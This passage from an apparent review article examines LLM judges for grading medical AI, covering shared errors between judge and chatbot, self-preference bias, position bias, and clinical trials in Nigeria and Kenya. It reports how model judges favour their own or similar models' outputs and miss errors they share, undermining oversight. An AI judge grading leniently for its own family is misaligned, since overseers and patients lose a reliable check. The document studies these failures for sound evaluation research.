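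Whether these numbers are realistic depends on what proportion of harmful errors the two models share. The 40% is made up, and Li and colleagues found no healthcare study that had checked its judge against models trained on non-overlapping data.

### Why not let the judge answer the question?

In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) argue that if a model knows enough medicine to grade answers, a developer would do better to have it write them, and that grades from a model that knows less are of little use. They conclude that doctors should do the grading. They work for John Snow Labs, which trained two of the three models that doctors compared in their study, but their argument doesn't depend on that comparison. Soboroff had already asked the same question about search, which was why a good judge of results shouldn't be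 used as the search engine.

Cost is one reason to use a model as a judge but not in the deployed system. A large, slow model might be too expensive to reply to every patient but affordable for a few thousand test cases. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* makes this argument but also notes that a developer can still use an expensive judge sparingly in deployment. For example, a chatbot could draft three answers and send the patient the one the judge rates highest.

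Supporters can also reply that checking is easier than answering. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), using 37 models and nine sets of problems. The models solved the problems, then marked their own and each other's solutions. The researchers measured a checker's benefit as the share of correct solutions among those it accepted, minus the share of correct solutions overall.

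Checking helped most with mathematics and logic, where an answer, like a completed Sudoku, can be hard to produce but easy to verify. It helped less with general knowledge and specialised science, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. None of the problem sets was clinical, but medical answers contain both kinds of task. Checking the arithmetic in a dose, or whether a summary matches the record, resembles checking a Sudoku. Recognising that ibuprofen is risky with lisinopril takes the same knowledge the chatbot needed to answer safely. The dilemma therefore applies most strongly when a judge grades medical knowledge without a rubric or reference answer.

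### Judges from other model families

The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different company or model family (a group of models with a common origin, such as OpenAI's GPT models). Li and colleagues recommend this, and MedHELM used a jury of models from three companies for the same reason. The remedy addresses two problems but works better on one of them.

Judge models tend to favour text from their own family, a bias called self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found this bias in all four families it tested and traced much of it to how probable the text is under the judge model. Language models work by assigning probabilities to words, and they assign higher probabilities to phrasing like their own. If those higher probabilities raise the score, a judge from another family should be fairer.

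Some experiments support the remedy. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking solutions from other model families. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to approve wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family.

But a judge from another company can still be similar to the model it grades. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) had nine judge models mark answers from many models without a reference answer. It measured similarity by how much the models' mistakes overlapped on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the study controlled for the models' accuracy. In one case, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a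 Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice test (51% against 41%).

Shared errors are harder to remove. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random wrong answers. This agreement was more common between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. Using one model's answers to mark the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones, which is the ceiling Soboroff described.

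Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing families may achieve so little. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one model's mistakes don't help predict the other's. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

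Suppose each of two models accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate reduces it to 2.0%. A more accurate judge can therefore prevent more shared errors than one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's.

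Gorbett and colleagues measured those correlations in 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity rather than its written output. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They could find some shared errors without human labels by presenting a claim and its opposite, because if two models accept both statements, each must be wrong about one of them. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the result looks like correct agreement.

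The newest models' errors may overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. In a larger set of frontier judges, errors by models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

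Adding more judges doesn't fix this. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another. By a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding similar judges could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent. The panel was about as accurate as its best member. Difficult items explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

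Law is closer to medicine because it also depends on specialised facts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Hossain and colleagues found one source of independence. The errors of frontier judges and much weaker open models correlated at only 0.07, so combining the two groups doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker models made many more mistakes. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and slightly more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

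None of these experiments used medical free text, so they don't show how many harmful errors a model judge would share with a medical chatbot. The South African jury's three judges came from different companies but missed some of the same errors, which hints that models from different families can share errors. Using a judge from another family is a sensible precaution against favouritism, but it doesn't provide external ground truth.

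### When the judge does not need to know the fact

The argument is weakest when someone else supplies the missing knowledge, as a doctor does by writing the kidney warning into the rubric. In the invented example, suppose that doctors' rubrics cover 30 of the 40 shared errors and that the judge also catches 90% of those. Its sensitivity then rises from 54% to 81%. Soboroff's exception applies here because the judge has information that the chatbot lacks.

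The rubric catches only the errors its writer foresaw. A chatbot might give the kidney warning and then recommend a dangerous alternative that no criterion mentions. Reference answers have similar limits. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference answer tend to credit wrong answers, while judges that rely on references alone miss whatever the references leave out. A model-written rubric may repeat the same omissions.

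Many errors also don't come from missing knowledge. A chatbot may have learned the correct dose and still copy it wrongly from the record, or fail to ask about kidney disease in a long conversation. A judge with the same training could catch either mistake because its only task is to check the finished answer. If most harmful errors are like these, a model judge will find most of them.

Clinicians also share errors. They learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, which sometimes recommend treatments that later turn out not to work, and models learn from those texts as well. If a chatbot recommended such a treatment, both the model judge and the clinician who validates the judge would mark the answer correct. Only patients' outcomes could show that all three were wrong.

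## The case that only what happens to patients settles the matter

People who hold the third view think only patient outcomes can settle whether a medical AI system works. They regard even a clinician's rating as a proxy, or stand-in, for those outcomes. A clinician who reads a note can rate only what somebody wrote down.

Ratings can also become a worse measure of care once clinicians or developers learn what makes a note score well, because they can then improve the notes faster than they improve the treatment.

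### Surrogate endpoints

Drug researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. They often measure a surrogate endpoint, a quicker or cheaper substitute for the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes.

The best-known failure of a surrogate came to light in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, more than double the death rate in the placebo group, where 26 of 743 died.

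In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to replace the real outcome. The central condition is that it must capture the treatment's whole effect. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about how the patient will fare. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, then

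P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The heart drugs failed this condition because they could trigger fatal rhythms themselves. Among patients with equally few extra beats, those on the drugs were more likely to die. Extra heartbeats did predict death, but that correlation was not enough to meet the condition.

Ratings of clinical notes could rise without patients getting healthier. Suppose careful clinicians examine patients thoroughly and also write good notes, so patients with higher-rated notes tend to be healthier. A hospital then introduces a tool that prompts everyone to fill in missing sentences. Ratings rise, but the examinations are no more thorough. The same score now means different things depending on whether the tool helped write the note. A model judge adds another step, because it predicts a clinician's rating, which must in turn predict the patient's outcome.

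### Assumptions that no benchmark can test

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) argues that improving a benchmark can solve only some of these problems. It divides the assumptions behind a benchmark into two kinds.

Task assumptions concern whether the test conversations resemble real ones. A developer can check these by collecting real questions about ibuprofen and comparing them with the invented ones. Outcome assumptions concern what happens outside the conversation, such as whether the woman stops taking ibuprofen after the chatbot warns her, and whether stopping protects her kidneys. A developer can't check these by working on the transcripts or the rubric, because the transcripts don't record what happens afterward.

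To show how much this might matter, Raman and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which members of the public used chatbots. Accuracy fell from 95% on the benchmark to 34% with real users. They attributed 31 percentage points of the drop to task assumptions and the other 30 to outcome assumptions. The second figure is what remained after they had accounted for two task assumptions, so it could include other causes. They present the analysis as an illustration from one study.

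The logic is sound, but a new chatbot doesn't always need its own outcome trial. Raman and colleagues accept that existing research can establish the link between a proxy and an outcome. If earlier studies have shown that people on lisinopril do better without ibuprofen, a developer only needs to show that the chatbot's users stop taking ibuprofen. They also concede that some outcomes take so long to appear that researchers have to find a reasonable proxy. The argument still requires somebody to have measured outcomes at some point in the chain of evidence.

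### Nigeria: readers, treating physicians and laboratory tests

Abaluck and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what a reader of clinical notes can miss. Their study covered 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano between January and May 2025. For each patient, a health worker with a three-year diploma wrote one care plan before receiving the language model's advice and another after.

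A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. After seeing any further test results, usually that evening or the next day, the physician rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which. During the early weeks, a software error always showed physicians the unassisted plan first, so Abaluck and colleagues used only the 491 later visits for these ratings. Their main analysis covers 450 of those visits.

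The health workers changed their prescriptions in response to the advice in 54% of visits, and in 95% they reported that the model had helped them provide better care.

Three academic physicians also reviewed the plans for 59 patients, and two of them read each case. They saw both plans, the treating physician's note and the test results, but never met the patients. The team chose these patients because the treating physician had rated the unassisted plan as especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The table gives the share of unassisted plans with a problem, followed by the change after the model's advice.

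| Who judged the plans | Patients | Any error | Risk of short-term harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians | 59 selected | 63.4%, down 15.8 points | 50.0%, down 12.5 points |
| Treating physicians | The same 59 | 93.2%, down 3.6 points | 90.5%, down 5.0 points |
| Treating physicians | 450 | 64.2%, down 0.9 points | 52.4%, down 1.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 450 | Not reported | 95.9%, down 1.1 points |

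Only the academic physicians' improvements are statistically significant. In the larger sample, the treating physicians' result is compatible with anything from a four-point fall in errors to a two-point rise. These physicians saw slightly fewer plans with missing medicines (down 2.5 points) or missing care instructions (down 2.2 points), but more tests that were unlikely to be useful.

With only 59 patients, the gap between the two groups of physicians is less certain than it looks. A rough calculation that treats their ratings as independent suggests that a gap this large in the error figures would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Their preferences differed more clearly. The academic physicians judged the assisted plan less harmful than the unassisted plan 25 percentage points more often than the reverse, while the treating physicians did so 7 points less often.

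Imperfect blinding probably doesn't explain the treating physicians' lack of enthusiasm. They correctly guessed which plan was assisted 58% of the time, but they tended to rate a plan higher if they believed the model had helped. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. In one example, a health worker planned to give naproxen, a painkiller similar to ibuprofen, to a woman with a joint problem and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model recommended checking her blood pressure again and, if it stayed high, treating it before starting the painkiller. A physician reading the plan could easily see this as an important improvement.

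The academic physicians had more training, so they may have better understood the long-term risks. But the treating physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking blood pressure tablets, or thought the tablets wouldn't help with the problem that had brought them in. The clinics' instructions to the model called high blood pressure a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. Nobody followed the patients long enough to learn which group was right. The plans also never affected anyone's treatment, so the study could not have measured their effect on health.

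The laboratory tests came closer to an independent answer. The team offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the physician had ordered them. It then counted how many of the patients who tested positive would have been tested under each plan.

| Condition | Patients with a positive result | Tested under the unassisted plan | Tested under the assisted plan | Tested by the treating physician |
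|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The model's advice led to 42 more tests for urinary infection and anaemia, only two of which were positive. It also removed 30 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. Health workers were no more likely to plan the right treatment for these conditions.

The treating physicians did no better on anaemia, ordering a test for only four of the 49 patients who had it. A model judge validated against these physicians would have learned to accept plans that missed anaemia. The laboratory result supports the third view better than anything the physicians said, because it revealed an omission the physicians shared with the health workers they were rating.

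### GPT-5 as a rater of harm

When Abaluck and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate harm, its ratings showed only a small, non-significant improvement, as the treating physicians' ratings did. Long-term harm fell by 2.0 points in GPT-5's ratings and by 0.9 in the treating physicians'. If reading notes makes assisted plans look better than they are, GPT-5's ratings should have agreed with the academic physicians' instead.

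This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that people who see patients rate strictly and models that read text rate generously. But GPT-5 rated the full blinded sample, so its figures are not directly comparable with the academic physicians' ratings of 59 selected patients. It also flagged a risk of short-term harm in 96% of unassisted plans, while the treating physicians flagged one in 52%. Ratings that find fault with nearly every plan do little to show which plans are better. GPT-5's ratings may agree with the physicians' conclusion for a different reason.

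Missing information in the notes explains only a small part of the model's weak performance as an adviser. In one test, the team replaced the health worker's description of each patient's symptoms and examination with the physician's, left the plan unchanged, and asked the model for new advice. Its suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to what the physician had done, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

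### Kenya: fewer errors in the notes

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the record as the clinician fills it in and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can then disregard the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had an AI decision-support tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 patient visits. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Two OpenAI models also rated the notes. The table shows how much less common errors were among clinicians with the tool.

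| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

Both models agreed with the physicians more closely than the physicians agreed with each other. By the usual standard for judge validation, the models could have replaced the panel. But GPT-4.1's estimate of the reduction in treatment errors was 1.7 times the physicians' estimate, so a judge can pass an agreement test and still give a noticeably different answer to the study's question.

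Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible cause: a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had revised their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and similar models then graded the notes. Penda also tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

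The physicians agreed only modestly on which notes contained errors, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Inconsistent ratings make the difference between two groups look smaller, so a more consistent judge could find a larger effect even without a bias toward the tool.

Physicians' ratings may have drifted too. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. The largest improvement was in patient history, the category that depends most on what the clinician writes down. Some clinicians probably asked better questions, while others may just have recorded more of the answers.

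Expert reviews of an earlier version of AI Consult also gave conflicting results. Penda's own quality team checked 100 cases and found no harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a later review of 1,469 records, in which a panel of physicians found actively harmful advice in 7.8%. If that were the true rate and both teams had used the same definition of harm, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. The panel also judged that 99% of the advice on managing patients followed local guidelines, so a near-perfect score for following guidelines did not rule out a substantial rate of harmful advice.

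In Penda's follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

The calls also showed how a poorly chosen patient outcome can mislead. Of the patients prescribed inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those prescribed only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think the first group felt they had received what they needed. Evaluators who counted visits to other clinics as failures could therefore reward unnecessary antibiotics.

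### Kenya: the randomised trial

A randomised trial then made a more serious attempt to measure outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported on 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The team assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide most of the care there, to work with or without AI Consult.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the resulting notes. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

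The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from the panel reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in. The outcome therefore depended partly on expert judgment, but that judgment was based on information about what happened after the visit.

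Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). On these raw figures, the odds of failure were 8% higher with the tool. But after adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77).

The team doesn't explain the reversal, but the uneven spread of patients across clinics suggests a likely cause. They randomised officers rather than patients, and at Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool while only 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline the figures were 90 and 585. If patients whose officers had the tool were concentrated in clinics where treatment fails more often, their overall failure rate could be higher even if the tool helped at every clinic.

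An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with few failures | 8 of 800 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Clinic with many failures | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 18 of 600 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but its combined failure rate is higher because most of its patients attended the clinic with many failures. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. Agweyu and colleagues don't report failure rates by clinic, so we can't confirm that this happened. Differences between individual officers could also have contributed.

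The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with effects from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and the interval makes an effect that large unlikely. It does not rule out a smaller benefit, which would still be well worth having because the tool costs only four cents per patient.

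The trial therefore does not establish whether better notes helped patients, and the improved ratings are not proof that they did. The prescribing data give some reason for caution about those ratings. Among patients with a fever, 42% of those in the tool group and 46% of the others received correct antibiotic treatment, including no antibiotic when none was needed. This comparison covered only 315 patients, so it could easily have missed an improvement. Still, the physicians' higher ratings for treatment plans were not matched by better prescribing in the trial's most direct measure of it.

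### Rare, slow and diluted

The trial's benefits to patients are hard to detect, partly because better advice can't do much for people who would recover anyway. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many people who visit a primary care clinic have conditions that get better without treatment. Only six patients died during the trial. Bilal Mateen, another author, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

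Outcomes also depend on much besides the model's advice. Patients may be unable to afford the medicine, stop taking it early, or catch something else. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between endpoints that researchers can clearly attribute to the model and those that matter more to patients, such as death. Randomisation prevents these influences from systematically favouring one group, but they still add noise. They also dilute the effect of the advice, because good advice helps only if the clinician accepts it and the patient follows it.

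In the Kenyan trial, officers fully followed the model's advice in 19.5% of 1,000 reviewed cases with red alerts and ignored it in 23.2%. If a trial finds no clear effect on outcomes, developers therefore can't tell from that result alone whether the advice was poor or clinicians didn't use it. They also need process measures. They can reasonably use a model judge to check whether the advice was correct, but should rely on the trial to measure patient benefit.

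Time is a further problem. The benefits of treating high blood pressure may take years to appear, so a 14-day trial could not have settled the disagreement between the Nigerian physicians. Models also change before a trial's results are published. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared in print about a year later, when GPT-4o was several generations old. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

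These replies are reasons why outcomes can't be the everyday test of each new version, but they aren't evidence that ratings measure the same thing as outcomes. If a benefit is too small for a trial of nearly 10,000 patients to detect, a higher score from a panel or a model judge doesn't make the benefit any more certain.

### Trials that did find a benefit

Outcome trials of medical AI can succeed, especially among seriously ill patients. BMJ Group's *AI-guided stroke system cut new vascular events by 27%* (2026) describes a trial of 21,603 stroke patients at 77 Chinese hospitals. The system analysed brain scans and recommended treatments. Over 12 months, patients at hospitals using the system had 27% fewer new strokes, heart attacks and related deaths.

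Hospitals with the system scored 91.4% for quality of care, a process measure, compared with 89.8% for the others, according to NR Times' *AI tool improves stroke care and outcomes, study finds*. An evaluator who looked only at these scores might have concluded that the system made almost no difference. There was also no significant difference in disability or deaths from all causes, so whether the system showed a benefit depended on which outcome the researchers counted. Because they randomised hospitals rather than patients, other differences between the hospitals may have affected the result.

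*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises an earlier trial that did find fewer deaths. An AI system read the electrocardiograms of 15,965 hospital patients and warned their doctors about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Topol, in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, notes that the warnings typically led to a transfer to intensive care, but nobody knows exactly how they saved lives. The writers of a rubric would have had trouble giving credit for a benefit they could not explain.

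Both systems dealt with narrow decisions in patients for whom bad outcomes were fairly common, which made a benefit much easier to detect than in Kenyan primary care. Neither was a language model giving general advice. Their results show that researchers can use patient outcomes to test medical AI, but they are weak evidence about chatbots.

Trials of language models often still measure the process of care rather than patient outcomes. In one trial, reported by Clinical Trials Arena, a model gave 66 physicians feedback on their treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The trial measured how well the physicians followed the treatment protocol. A planned American trial will test ChatGPT-5 with 1,000 intensive care patients. Deaths are common among such patients, but the trial's main endpoint is medical errors, according to the copy of its registry entry on MedPath. Another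 copy, on ClinicalTrialsFind, lists December 2028 as the completion date for collecting data on that endpoint.

Researchers could test whether ratings are a good surrogate by measuring both ratings and outcomes in many trials. If larger improvements in ratings reliably went with larger improvements in patients' health, evaluators would have grounds to use ratings alone for similar systems. The few existing results don't show such a pattern. In Kenya, physicians' ratings improved substantially while the effect on patients remained uncertain. In China, the quality score rose by less than two points while strokes and heart attacks fell by about a quarter.

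## Does agreement with clinicians show that a judge is right?

Supporters of model judges argue that a judge is as good as another physician if it agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other. Suppose a panel's consensus is correct, and each physician matches it on 85% of safe-or-unsafe verdicts, making mistakes independently of the others. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of the time. By that standard, a model judge that agrees with physicians 74.5% of the time is as good as another physician.

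Whether a judge is really equivalent to a physician depends on which mistakes it makes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 chatbot answers contain an error, and two judges make the same number of mistakes in grading them. One judge makes its mistakes at random, as the physicians do, while the other's mistakes all consist of approving errors that it shares with the chatbot.

| | Judge with random mistakes | Judge with shared errors |
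|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 200 | 170 | 50 |
| Correct answers wrongly flagged, out of 800 | 120 | 0 |
| Agreement with the consensus | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement with one physician | 74.5% | 74.5% |

The second judge misses three-quarters of the errors but has the same percent agreement. Its kappa against the consensus would be lower (0.35 rather than 0.60), and its sensitivity much lower. The parity argument therefore also requires that the judge's errors be independent of those of the system under test, which percent agreement with physicians does not measure.

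### What counts as agreement

A loose definition can make agreement look high. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine had four medical experts and GPT-4 compare 246 pairs of summaries, choosing the better summary or calling a tie. GPT-4 matched at least one expert 83% of the time, but all four experts agreed on only 19% of the pairs, so on most pairs more than one answer counted as agreement.

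By this definition, a judge choosing at random among the three options would match at least one expert on between 60% and 87% of pairs. It would match one-third of the time when the experts were unanimous (19% of pairs), two-thirds of the time when they were split between two options, and always when they used all three. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority verdict on only about 52% of pairs, and with individual experts on 37% to 51%.

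The average kappa between experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets. Many of the summaries may have been about equally good, since the experts' majority verdict was a tie for nearly half the pairs. But when experts agree this little, a judge can match their level of agreement without showing much skill.

A fairer method compares the judge with the panel's consensus, and each physician with the consensus of the other physicians. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) did this with MedQADE, a benchmark of 3,800 German questions from medical students' revision flashcards. Five language models answered each question. Ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. All ten marked the answers to the same 200 questions. Two physicians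 marked the answers to each remaining question, and the tenth physician added a vote when they reached no majority. Nine models then marked the same answers.

On the shared questions, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the consensus, compared with 0.709 for the average physician against the consensus of the other nine. The comparison was fair and the judge nearly matched the average physician, but the similar figures don't prove that the two are equivalent.

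Another judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, would have looked better under a less careful comparison. Its kappa with the consensus was 0.616, well below the physicians' 0.709. But the average kappa between two individual physicians was only 0.612, so comparing the judge's agreement with the consensus to that figure would have put it level with the physicians. MedHELM's jury benefited from the same kind of mismatch.

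### Agreement without clinical caution

The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the questions they considered easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine model judges abstained on no more than 0.51% of the 19,000 answers, and two of those seven, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The other two judges, which were the smallest models, abstained on 4% and 6%, but not clearly more often on the hard questions.

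Philipp and colleagues left abstentions out of the agreement figures. The physicians' 0.709 covers only answers they felt able to mark, while the judge's 0.694 covers every answer on which the panel reached a consensus. If anything, this makes the accuracy of the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, more impressive, but it also means the agreement figure does not measure caution. The judge differed from the consensus on about 12% of the answers and did not signal doubt about any of them.

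A model trained on text from every specialty may have less reason to abstain than a neurologist grading a question about skin disease. But a developer who wants clinicians to review the uncertain cases can't use these verdicts to find them.

The same benchmark provides some evidence about whether judges share errors with the systems they grade. Five of the nine judges had also written answers. Four of them marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct 4 points less often. When judges graded a different model from their own family, they were more lenient in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points.

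Shared errors would produce this pattern, since a model that gets a fact wrong when it answers a question will probably get it wrong again when it marks the answer. However, the comparison was with other judges, so a judge that marked all answers leniently would also appear to favor its own. A clearer test would count how often each judge approved answers that physicians had marked wrong, separately for its own answers and those of other models.

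### What changes when a judge replaces the panel

A hospital can't tell from agreement figures which of its decisions would change if it used a model judge instead of experts. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* addresses this with four sets of documents from a German university hospital. The judges were six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They rated summaries of medical reports and nursing notes on scales, compared pairs of discharge summaries, and looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. Clinical experts had already assessed all the texts.

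For each format, the researchers chose a judge that agreed relatively well with the experts and worked out what would happen if that judge replaced them.

| Format | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on a scale | 57.2% of ratings changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Comparisons of two texts | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Search for errors | 10% of major or critical errors missed | 5% to 18% |

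The 57.2% is less bad than it sounds, because it counts even one-point changes. Another clinician would have changed some ratings too. The audit's benchmark for a human rater was an average error of 0.53 points on the report summaries and 0.82 on the nursing summaries. Most judges roughly matched this on the nursing summaries, but all did significantly worse on the report summaries.

More worryingly, the chosen judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, overrated the report summaries' conciseness by 1.3 points on average and their accuracy by 0.7 points. It underrated their thoroughness by about half a point. A hospital that required a minimum accuracy score could therefore approve summaries that its own experts would reject.

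The judge that missed 10% of serious errors was the best of those tested. The worst, Google's medical model MedGemma, missed 87% with one version of its instructions. The best judge also raised many false alarms, so clinicians would have to spend time checking harmless passages.

Better instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. No set of instructions improved any model in all three formats. Detailed rules for each criterion made the scale ratings less accurate for all the models tested, although the judge that Genovese and colleagues describe improved when its developers added scoring guidelines. Showing the judges examples of expert ratings significantly reduced the error for three of the models.

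The audit also reports that, for ratings on a scale, judges diverged most from the experts where the experts were unanimous. This measure compares the whole spread of ratings. If every expert gives a 4, a judge that gives a 3 matches none of them, but if the experts range from 2 to 5, a 3 falls within their range. Measured by distance from the experts' median rating, the judges were slightly more accurate where experts agreed more. The audit's finding of greater divergence therefore shows that judges still depart from experts in clear-cut cases, but not that they do worse on those cases.

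The audit used only open-weight models because European privacy law restricts hospitals from sending patient data to outside companies. The researchers compressed the larger models to fit their hardware, which may have reduced the models' accuracy. All the experts came from one hospital. The audit tested each format on different documents, so the poor results for comparisons may be partly due to the discharge summaries rather than the format.

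### Position and authorship

A judge's verdict can change when only the order of the texts changes. In the German audit, swapping the two discharge summaries reversed between 17% and 34% of the judges' verdicts. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdict depended on the order for an average of 25% of pairs, ranging from 12% for one set of patients' questions to 36% for one set of medical answers.

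Researchers can detect this bias without a clinician. But if they accept a winner only when the judge picks it in both orders, they may have no usable verdict on up to a third of the pairs.

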